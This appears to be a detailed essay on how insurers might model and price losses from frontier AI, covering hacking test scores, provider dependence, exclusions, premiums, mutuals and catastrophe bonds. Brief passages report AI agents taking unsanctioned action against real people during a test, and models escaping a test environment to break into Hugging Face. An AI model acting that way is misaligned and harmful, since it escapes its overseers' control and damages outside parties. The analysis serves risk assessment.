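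An insurer using these models would face further problems. The models assume that defenders don't respond and that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards. They start from attacks that already occur, so they can't model entirely new kinds of attack. They mainly estimate the average yearly cost worldwide, but an insurer also needs the probability of a very large loss. The same $81 million could come from 135 separate ransomware claims or from one attack that hits 135 companies at once, and only the second is an accumulation problem.

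*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research institute GovAI, comes closer to a catastrophe. It covers programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, like the NotPetya malware of 2017. It reports a small survey in which cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters estimated the probability of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to create the software exploits such worms need. An insurer could use such an estimate as an event rate, but it would first have to judge how widely that ability had spread.

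### Why a test score is not a yearly rate

Test scores for AI hacking are plentiful and can change greatly within months. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into the British institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute reported that in April the first model to complete an easier network did so in only three of ten attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 and that its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

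This is strong evidence of what the models can do, but the success rate is a conditional probability, the chance of success given that someone attempts this attack under these conditions. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Insurers need the number of successful attacks per year on the companies they cover, which depends on several quantities the test didn't measure. The invented example below keeps the test score at 100%.

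| | Strong safeguards and defenses | Weak safeguards and defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that the attacker gets an unrestricted model | 1% | 20% |
| Chance of success in the test | 100% | 100% |
| Chance that real defenders fail to stop the attack | 10% | 30% |
| Successful attacks per year | 1 | 60 |

The same score is compatible with yearly rates that differ by a factor of 60. The number of attempts would probably change too, since a $50 attack may attract people who would never have paid for a skilled hacker.

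The chance of getting an unrestricted model may rise quickly, because anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute found that two recent open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that this didn't predict whether open models would match closed models' latest jumps. Defenses may change as well. After the December test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that organizations must reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

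Scores have limits even as measures of ability. A test that two models solve every time can't show which is more dangerous. Difficulty ratings are also rough. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular's report on its own tests, the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the "easy" challenges and 17% of the "hard" ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63% and 39%. SaferAI's method depends on ranking problems by difficulty, so such rough ratings would add error to its estimates.

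OpenAI also defines its "Critical" level of cyber risk by ability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A developer can use such a threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but it doesn't include a yearly rate of events.

Tests are more useful for comparing customers. If identical simulated attacks succeed against one company's agent 5% of the time and against another's 20%, the second is probably the worse risk, even if nobody knows how often real attackers will try. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use such results in pricing. An insurer would still have to check that test failures correlate with claims.

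### Who depends on whom, and who would pay

An AI modeler needs to know which provider, cloud company and software each customer depends on, just as a hurricane modeler needs to know each building's address. Trout and colleagues write that nobody systematically tracks how many AI agents share these dependencies. Cyber insurers already map suppliers, but a customer may not know which AI model its software vendor uses, and the vendor can switch models overnight. A list of suppliers also misses some connections, because agents deal with other companies' agents.

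The vulnerability function needs a measure of intensity to replace wind speed. For an outage, the obvious choice is its length. For wrong decisions, the loss depends on what an agent is allowed to do and how long its errors go unnoticed. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments a day and a faulty update makes 2% of them wrong for ten days. The company loses $40,000 if the average payment is $200, and $4 million if it is $20,000. An insurer can inspect payment limits and monitoring much as it inspects storm shutters, but it has few claims from which to estimate how much they reduce losses.

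Liability determines whose insurer pays. Suppose a bank's agent makes transfers that cost customers $10 million. The bank's insurer compensates them, then recovers $6 million from the insurer of the software company that built the agent. The software company's contract with its AI model provider limits the provider's liability to $1 million, so the software company's insurer can recover only that much. The bank's insurer ends up paying $4 million, the software company's insurer $5 million and the provider $1 million. If a court refused to enforce the contract limit, the provider might pay $6 million and the software company's insurer nothing. Such a ruling would shift losses in every similar case, including those an insurer had already priced.

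The financial module is the easiest to reuse, but insurers would need to define an "event", as the dispute over the World Trade Center showed. If a flawed AI model causes 60 claims of $10 million each over six months, the total is $600 million. A reinsurance contract that covers losses above $100 million per event would pay $500 million if the flaw counts as one event, but nothing if each claim is a separate event. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies specify what makes losses part of the same event.

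### Pricing 2,000 policies

A hypothetical insurer sells 2,000 AI policies, each with a $10 million limit. If 30% of its customers depend on one model provider and 10% of those claim the full limit after a serious failure, the insurer pays 60 claims, totaling $600 million. The table shows the price of covering this event at two yearly rates of occurrence, using the same risk load and expenses as the first section.

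| | Yearly rate of 0.5% | Yearly rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $3 million | $30 million |
| Expected cost per policy | $1,500 | $15,000 |
| Expected cost per policy that depends on the provider | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Premium per policy for this event | $7,900 | $38,900 |
| Chance of no such event in two years | 99% | 90% |

The tenfold gap in the rate becomes a fivefold gap in the premium, because the risk load grows more slowly than the expected loss. Two years without an event would barely help the insurer choose between the columns.

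Errors in the other modules matter too. If 60% of the customers depend on the provider and 20% of them claim in full, the event costs $2.4 billion, four times as much. The insurer could estimate the share of dependent customers more accurately by asking customers and their vendors which models they use. It would then know which 600 customers create the risk, and could charge them for it and not the other 1,400.

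The insurer could also set an exposure limit without knowing the rate, as terrorism insurers do. To limit the loss from this event to $300 million, it could cover at most 300 customers that depend on the same provider. That would be difficult in the current market. If three providers supply 80% of deployments, the largest supplies at least 26.7%. An insurer whose 2,000 customers matched the market would have at least 533 that depend on one provider, and a modeled loss of at least $533 million. It can't spread its customers across many providers the way a hurricane insurer spreads them across regions, so it would have to sell fewer policies or lower their limits.

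### How the problem compares with terrorism

| Part of the model | Terrorism | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Deliberate attacks | Deliberate attacks, accidents and legal changes |
| Defenses | Guards may move an attack to another target | Safeguards may move an attack, but fixing an accidental flaw doesn't |
| Damage | Blast engineering, mostly limited by distance | Depends on permissions, duration and shared suppliers |
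| Change in the threat | Mostly over years | Within months |
| Past events | Few costly attacks | Many small incidents, no insured catastrophe |
| Private information | Held by governments | Held mostly by AI developers |

The line between attacks and accidents is less clear for AI than for bombs. The AI Security Institute disclosed that during a routine test in 2026, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations. An insurer that had modeled only attacks by criminals would have left out such an event, and an insurer that covered cyberattacks might have had to argue about whether it counted as a cyberattack.

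AI accidents are easier to study than terrorist attacks in one respect, because testers can run the same AI system thousands of times. But this kind of testing works poorly for rare failures. If a system completes 10,000 test tasks without a serious error, its rate of serious errors could still be as high as 0.03% (at 95% confidence), which would be 300 a day for a system that does a million tasks a day.

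Developers can also repair a flaw for all their customers at once, which would shorten some events. Trout and colleagues consider fast repairs an underappreciated advantage of AI. But a faulty update can spread just as fast, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024.

Rapid change is a bigger obstacle to modeling frontier AI than it was to modeling terrorism. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the AI Security Institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete had doubled every 4.7 months, compared with its estimate of eight months three months earlier. At the faster pace, task length grows almost sixfold during a one-year policy. Losses need not grow as fast, but an insurer that sets a rate in January has little reason to trust it in December. Longer records won't solve this, because the early data will come from systems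 that customers no longer use.

Incident records are growing but are hard to turn into rates. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses media reports collected by the OECD through August 2026 and finds a rapid rise in misuse and crime. But companies' spending on frontier AI grew more than 300% in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues, so if incidents had doubled that year, they would have fallen by more than half per dollar spent. Media reports also miss failures that nobody notices and lawsuits that companies settle privately.

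Developers have much better records of their own systems, and some outsiders can now see more of them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Both companies can redact some of what the evaluators publish. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

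Insurers could use less sensitive data, like the totals of secret plots that Ulrich requested for terrorism. For AI, the equivalent would be the number of serious failures and near-misses, the hours agents worked, and the share of failures that safeguards stopped. These figures would reveal little about how a developer trains its models, but they could damage its reputation. Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will share near-misses voluntarily and recommend that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents. The European Union's AI Act already requires some incident reports, but only regulators will have access to many of them.

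## Whether such models could move AI premiums

A catastrophe model can change premiums only for cover that insurers price. In 2026 insurers did not price most cover for AI failures separately, and many were preparing to stop providing it.

### The market in 2026

Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is "silent", meaning it sits in cyber, liability and other policies that never mention AI. A business with such a policy may believe it is insured until a court rules that it is not. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend the company against thousands of claims over social media addiction, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

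Insurers have begun writing exclusions, as they did after September 11. Since January 2026, standard wording from ISO has let them exclude generative AI from general liability coverage. More than 60 insurers have filed AI exclusions, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. Insurers can choose whether to use an approved exclusion, and AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. In July ISO's owner, Verisk, confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

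Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) points out that exclusions may be hard to apply when nobody can prove whether AI was involved. W. R. Berkley's wording avoids this problem by excluding claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI. But a business could then lose cover because a plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint.

The market for explicit AI cover is small. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured AI systems against performing below an agreed standard. Armilla, which works with Lloyd's insurers, covers model errors and agent failures up to $25 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million of cover to businesses whose agents pass its audit.

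*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked 55 AI threats against 26 insurance products and exclusions in May 2026, and found enough public evidence to classify 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Insurers claimed to cover the threat in 243 of these and excluded it in 91, and their position was unclear in the other 127. These counts make cover look more common than it is, because the study relied on marketing and public filings instead of signed policies, and 14 of the 26 products were designed for AI. A table that CSIS reproduces from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, compares 14 AI risks with eight ordinary types of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded.

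The explicit policies don't closely match the incidents on record. A companion study that Leung and colleagues describe found no cases of model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, among 3,054 publicly documented incidents, yet seven products covered it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Drift may go unreported, but insurers were probably also drawn to it because it is easy to measure and to define in a contract.

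Companies that build frontier models can buy little cover relative to the claims against them. In late 2025 OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to people quoted in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, though another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a single copyright settlement. Both companies have reportedly considered captives, which would let them set money aside but would pass risk to others only if the captives bought reinsurance.

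### Four conditions

The history of terrorism insurance suggests four conditions that a peril must meet before a model can do much to premiums:

1. Insurers are liable for the loss. If they exclude a peril, an estimate of its cost has no effect on what they charge.
2. The worst case has a cap. Without one, the cost of capital can be so much larger than the expected loss that the estimate hardly matters.
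3. Regulators, reinsurers and rating agencies accept the model. Regulators' objections cut ISO's modeled terrorism loss costs for the riskiest cities by about 70%.
4. Insurers can observe differences between customers. Terrorism insurers knew where a building stood but rarely gave its owner credit for guards.

The price level depends mostly on the first three conditions. Price differentiation also needs the fourth, but it can work even with a poor estimate of how often losses happen. The table applies the conditions to three kinds of AI loss.

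| | Ordinary failures by businesses using AI | Failure at a shared model provider | Society-wide catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are insurers liable? | Often, but exclusions are spreading | Unclear under many policies | Only for the developer's small amount of cover |
| Is the worst case capped? | Yes, by policy limits | Only if insurers limit the total | No |
| Would others accept the model? | Probably, as claims accumulate | Its loss estimates more than its rates | Not yet |
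| Can insurers see differences? | Yes, by testing | Partly, from suppliers and backups | Partly, for a few developers |
| Could a model move the price level? | Yes | A little | Hardly |
| Could it improve price differentiation? | Yes | By dependence on a provider | Only if someone has to provide cover |

### Ordinary failures

When a business's AI agent harms a customer, the business usually can't pass the cost to the company that built the model. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and other providers offer similar terms, though the main providers agree to cover copyright claims. If a business pays $50,000 a year for a model and its agent causes $2 million of other damage, it can recover at most $50,000 from the provider. The business's own insurer bears most of the remaining loss, unless the policy excludes AI.

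Insurers can estimate the size of many AI losses from claims they have already paid because, as Trout and colleagues point out, a data breach or a copied text costs about the same whether a person or an AI system caused it. CSIS argues that nobody can estimate the average loss, because one kind of failure, confidently stated false content, has cost anything from 812 Canadian dollars for an airline's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic. That range is misleading because Anthropic's settlement was over how it obtained and used books, not a business's use of a chatbot, and an insurer would never put the two companies in the same class.

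For the frequency, they propose using tests of each customer's system until claims data accumulate. Their formula is

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor / (1 − profit margin)

where exposure is how much the customer uses AI, and the three factors adjust for safeguards, industry and the chance of a shared failure. An insurer would also have to add its expenses.

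Suppose two companies have customer-service agents that each hold a million conversations a year. Tests suggest that one conversation in 500,000 leads to a claim at the first company and one in 125,000 at the second. An average claim costs $40,000, so the expected losses are $80,000 and $320,000 a year. With a system factor of 1, a sector factor of 1.2, an accumulation factor of 1.25 and a profit margin of 10%, the premiums are about $133,000 and $533,000. If claims turn out to cost twice as much, both premiums are far too low, but the second company should still pay four times as much as the first.

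Some evidence suggests that such differences exist and that testers can find them. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from models of similar ability, the results varied dramatically, which Trout and colleagues attribute largely to the developers' safeguards. Cyber insurers already price similar differences, but their discounts for excellent security only go up to 25%, which is far smaller than a fourfold difference in premium.

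Testing also has to be cheap relative to the premium. A $20,000 test is reasonable for the second company but not for a shop that pays $2,000 a year in premiums. Trout and colleagues accept that detailed assessments won't work for many customers, and hope that automated scans and usage data from model providers will take the place of those assessments.

For ordinary failures, insurers will find it harder to keep the overall price level right than the price differences between customers. AIUC compared indexes of AI incidents and AI use from 2023 to 2025. Incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350%, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over two years. AIUC warns that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. If the trend is real, an insurer that set its price per conversation from last year's incident rate would charge 2.25 times the right price. An insurer that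 charged by company revenue could charge too little, because its customers' incidents would double while their revenue might barely change.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did. The cyber market also began tiny, and they value it at $16.6 billion in the United States alone. They may well be right that businesses will be able to buy insurance for ordinary AI failures. But a large market doesn't necessarily reward careful customers, and critics of cyber insurance say the cyber market didn't.

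### The argument from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers will make AI safer, because they think insurers are unlikely either to model AI risks accurately or to get customers to limit them. The evidence comes from cyber insurers. According to CSIS's summary of the research, these insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped to finance more attacks.

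The second premise doesn't depend on a lack of data, so better models would not undermine it. If one insurer demands quarterly tests and a rival asks only for a short questionnaire, many businesses will choose the rival. This may happen even if the first insurer has the better estimate of the risk, at least until the rival has had a few years of heavy losses.

Trout (2026) replies to both premises in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Trout is a research fellow at AIUC, which sells AI insurance and would benefit if governments relied on it. The article discloses this and adds that Trout finished the underlying research before joining and that AIUC did not fund it.

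On the first premise, Trout argues that every new risk lacks a loss history, and that AI is easier to study than nuclear power was because testers can attack a working system cheaply. Cyber insurers also now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some requirements, such as two-factor authentication. CSIS maintains that cyber insurers never acquired tools to see inside their customers' security. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an outside scan can find an unprotected server but can't show whether employees follow the rules.

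On the second premise, Trout argues that insurance can do some good even if insurers can't tell careful companies from careless ones. A premium based on size, industry and scale of use still rises when a company does more of a risky activity, so it discourages excess. This works only if the premium is large compared with the benefit of the activity. The first company in the example pays about 13 cents per conversation. If its agent saves $2 per conversation compared with a human employee, the premium will hardly reduce its use of AI. If the insurer charged both companies the same 13 cents, neither could lower its premium by making its conversations safer.

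A crude premium can also leave out the dangerous activity entirely. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of models with their safeguards off when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer was using those models, so a premium based on OpenAI's sales or its customers' usage would not have reflected the danger. Insurers could also charge for internal testing if they knew about it.

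### A failure at a shared provider

Many policies don't specify who would pay if a widely used model failed. Leung and colleagues found no product that publicly covers the accumulated losses of many insurers' customers. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures at model providers for now, but admit that enforcing such an exclusion requires good evidence. If an agent gives a customer false information, the fault may lie in the underlying model or in how the business set up the agent. An investigator would need detailed logs, and might have to run the same request on the model alone to see whether the error recurs.

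According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but not an error at a provider that leads to thousands of claims at once. A policy limit caps the loss from a single customer in advance, but an insurer may not know how many of its customers depend on a shared model. The total alone can't explain Kalinich's distinction, because 10,000 claims of $50,000 also come to $500 million.

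Policy limits bound what insurers pay after a provider failure, and a premium has to cover the expected loss and the cost of capital, not the maximum loss every year. Leung and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they call the maximum loss unbounded and argue that customers would never pay a premium that priced it. In the earlier example of 2,000 policies, cover for a $600 million provider failure cost $7,900 per policy if the failure had a yearly rate of 0.5%, and $38,900 if the rate was 5%. In a Geneva Association survey, more than two thirds of corporate insurance buyers said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit AI cover. For a business that now pays $100,000 in premiums, that is at least $10,000 more, which is enough for the lower price but perhaps not for the higher one.

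Insurers therefore need the rate, but Gen Re thinks they can't know it. It compares the problem to betting on a marble drawn from an urn. If one marble in 20 is amber, the chance of drawing amber is 5%, and anyone can work out a fair bet. If nobody knows how many are amber, the chance could be anything from 0% to 100%. Gen Re argues that failures of widely used AI models are like the second case, so any probability a catastrophe model gives for them is only an assumption. As a reinsurer, Gen Re benefits from policies that limit what it might pay, but its argument doesn't depend on that.

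Even without knowing how often AI providers fail, an insurer can charge more to a business that would lose more from a failure or that has no working backup. Suppose two people bet that a marble drawn from the same urn will be amber, and one would win $2 million and the other $1 million. The first bet should cost twice as much as the second, even if nobody knows what is in the urn and so can't work out the fair price of either.

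Even so, a large charge for uncertainty can undermine these price differences. If the two companies with customer-service agents were a tenth of their size, they would pay about $10,700 and $42,700 for ordinary failures alone. Adding $38,900 to each premium for a provider failure would bring the totals to $49,600 and $81,600. The safer company would still save $32,000, but almost four fifths of its premium would pay for a risk that its own care doesn't affect. It would have a stronger reason than the other company to drop the insurance, which would leave the insurer with the riskier customers. The formula that Trout and colleagues propose has a different fault. It multiplies the charges together, so a company with fewer ordinary failures would also pay less for a provider failure, even if it depended on the provider just as heavily.

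### When experts disagree about the rate

Heitfield found that Florida homeowners paid higher premiums where hurricane models' estimates differed, and estimates of AI risk could differ much more widely. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded in June 2026 that insurers must "price uncertainty rather than risk" because AI developers restrict access to some of their best models and public tests no longer distinguish between the top ones.

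An insurer can respond to such a disagreement in several ways. In the table, the yearly rate of the provider failure is 0.5% in one model and 5% in another. The insurer has the same 2,000 policies as before, and 60 customers claim in full.

| Insurer's response | Premium per policy at 0.5% | Premium per policy at 5% | Insurer pays after a failure | Customers bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover up to $10 million each | $7,900 | $38,900 | $600 million | $0 |
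| Cover up to $500,000 each | $390 | $1,950 | $30 million | $570 million |
| Exclude provider failures | $0 | $0 | $0 | $600 million |

With full cover, the disagreement changes the price by $31,000 per policy. An insurer may go bankrupt if it charges the lower price or find no customers if it charges the higher one. The $500,000 limit reduces the difference to about $1,560, which the insurer can absorb in its risk load. The insurer still needs a catastrophe model to estimate how many customers would claim together, but the model affects how much cover it sells more than what it charges.

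A business still has reason to protect itself when its policy limits or excludes a loss. A company without cover for provider failures would bear the whole loss, so it benefits directly from keeping a backup. This incentive could be stronger than any discount an insurer would have offered, provided the company knows about the exclusion and would survive the loss. However, the company can't share the risk with an insurer, and it may also lose the insurer's advice about which backups work.

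Leung and colleagues expect insurers to limit cover for provider failures and introduce outright exclusions before any government program appears, and the incentives in the table support that forecast. Leung and colleagues add that a second provider helps only if the business can switch to it. An insurer could require a business to test the switch as a condition of cover, which would reward preparation without requiring agreement on a yearly rate.

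### Society-wide catastrophes

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion, and almost none above that. Liability gives insurers little reason to price the larger ones. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that damages for a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible policy. Once the developer is bankrupt, further harm costs it nothing. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion, $300 million of insurance, and a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $300,000. Even a premium based on a perfect model would therefore reflect only 0.03% of the expected harm.

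Laws could require developers to carry more insurance or make them liable without proof of negligence. California's 2025 law on frontier AI does neither. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, it requires large developers to report risks and safeguards and caps financial penalties at $1 million per violation.

A government backstop could cap what private insurers pay. CSIS favors a layered design based partly on Trout and colleagues' proposal and partly on nuclear liability law. Private insurers would pay roughly the first $500 million, a pool funded by the AI industry would cover losses up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and the government would cover losses above that. CSIS would delay the backstop until there are enough loss data to set its terms. Waiting makes sense for chatbot errors and shared outages, but years of small claims would be little help in estimating the rate of a catastrophe.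 Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed auditors of AI systems, sponsored the CSIS paper, which also recommends licensing such auditors.

### A mutual insurer for developers

Trout proposes that frontier developers insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A central premise is that pooling works badly for a handful of companies that might each suffer an enormous loss. An insurer that can't rely on pooling has to protect itself by modeling how accidents happen, monitoring its customers and requiring safeguards. Such a model could show which precautions reduce risk most, even if its estimate of how many accidents happen each year was poor.

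In a hypothetical example, five developers agree to share losses equally, and a careless member has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident. That member's risk costs each of the other four an average of $20 million a year. They have good reason to demand better safeguards, and as developers they are better placed than most insurers to judge those safeguards.

The same knowledge could also cause problems, because developers compete for customers and researchers. A member might demand a safeguard mainly to slow a rival. Each member would also have to reveal details of unreleased models to an insurer that its competitors partly own. Trout modeled the proposal on the nuclear industry, where power companies had fewer secrets to keep from one another. The mutual's success would depend on independent staff and strict confidentiality, which could reduce these problems.

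A mutual is also unlikely to form on its own, since the largest developers can set up captives instead. Trout therefore recommends that governments require catastrophe cover and forbid developers from meeting the requirement with a captive that insures only its owner. Even then, premiums might not follow the estimated risk closely. Nuclear liability premiums barely fell as reactors became safer, so a mutual might reduce risk more through inspections and membership conditions than through its prices.

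### Bonds that would put a price on catastrophe

Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil's *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes raising the money from investors instead, through catastrophe bonds that would pay out after a defined AI disaster. Each developer would pay its investors a yearly return, plus a surcharge that depended on an independent safety rating.

Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year. Because the risk is new, investors would demand a further four to six times that amount, for a total return of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is at most a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement, though they think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

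The surcharge would reward safety only slightly at first. If each developer has $80 million of cover, and the safest pays 10% of that a year while the riskiest pays 14%, the safest saves $3.2 million a year. Reti and Weil write that frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, so a saving of that size would rarely change their plans.

The bonds' prices would also roughly show how large investors think the risk is. Investors in past catastrophe bonds have demanded about three to six times the expected loss, so buyers of an AI bond that paid 12% might expect to lose 2% to 4% a year. They might also demand extra because an AI disaster would probably hurt their technology shares too, and the same price would then imply a lower chance of disaster.

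Trout and colleagues answer that someone would still have to do the costly work of assessing the risk before investors would buy the bonds. Developers know far more about their systems than investors do, and catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover even in the cyber market. Weil is also one of that report's many co-authors, and the original proposal partly allows for this problem by relying on a safety rating that doesn't exist yet. If investors mostly followed the rating, the price would reflect it and add little information. The price would add more if investors did their own research, but a $500 million market may be too small to pay for much of that.

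The bonds would also need a clear definition of a disaster. A court judgment would measure the loss accurately but could take years. A technical trigger, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to a set amount of resources, would pay quickly but might not match the damage. Leung and colleagues say that no such bonds have appeared because there is no accepted trigger.

Reti and Weil argue that if investors refused to buy the bonds, this would suggest that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse because they distrusted the trigger or could not judge the developer. The scarcity of terrorism bonds, for example, is poor evidence of how often terrorists will attack.
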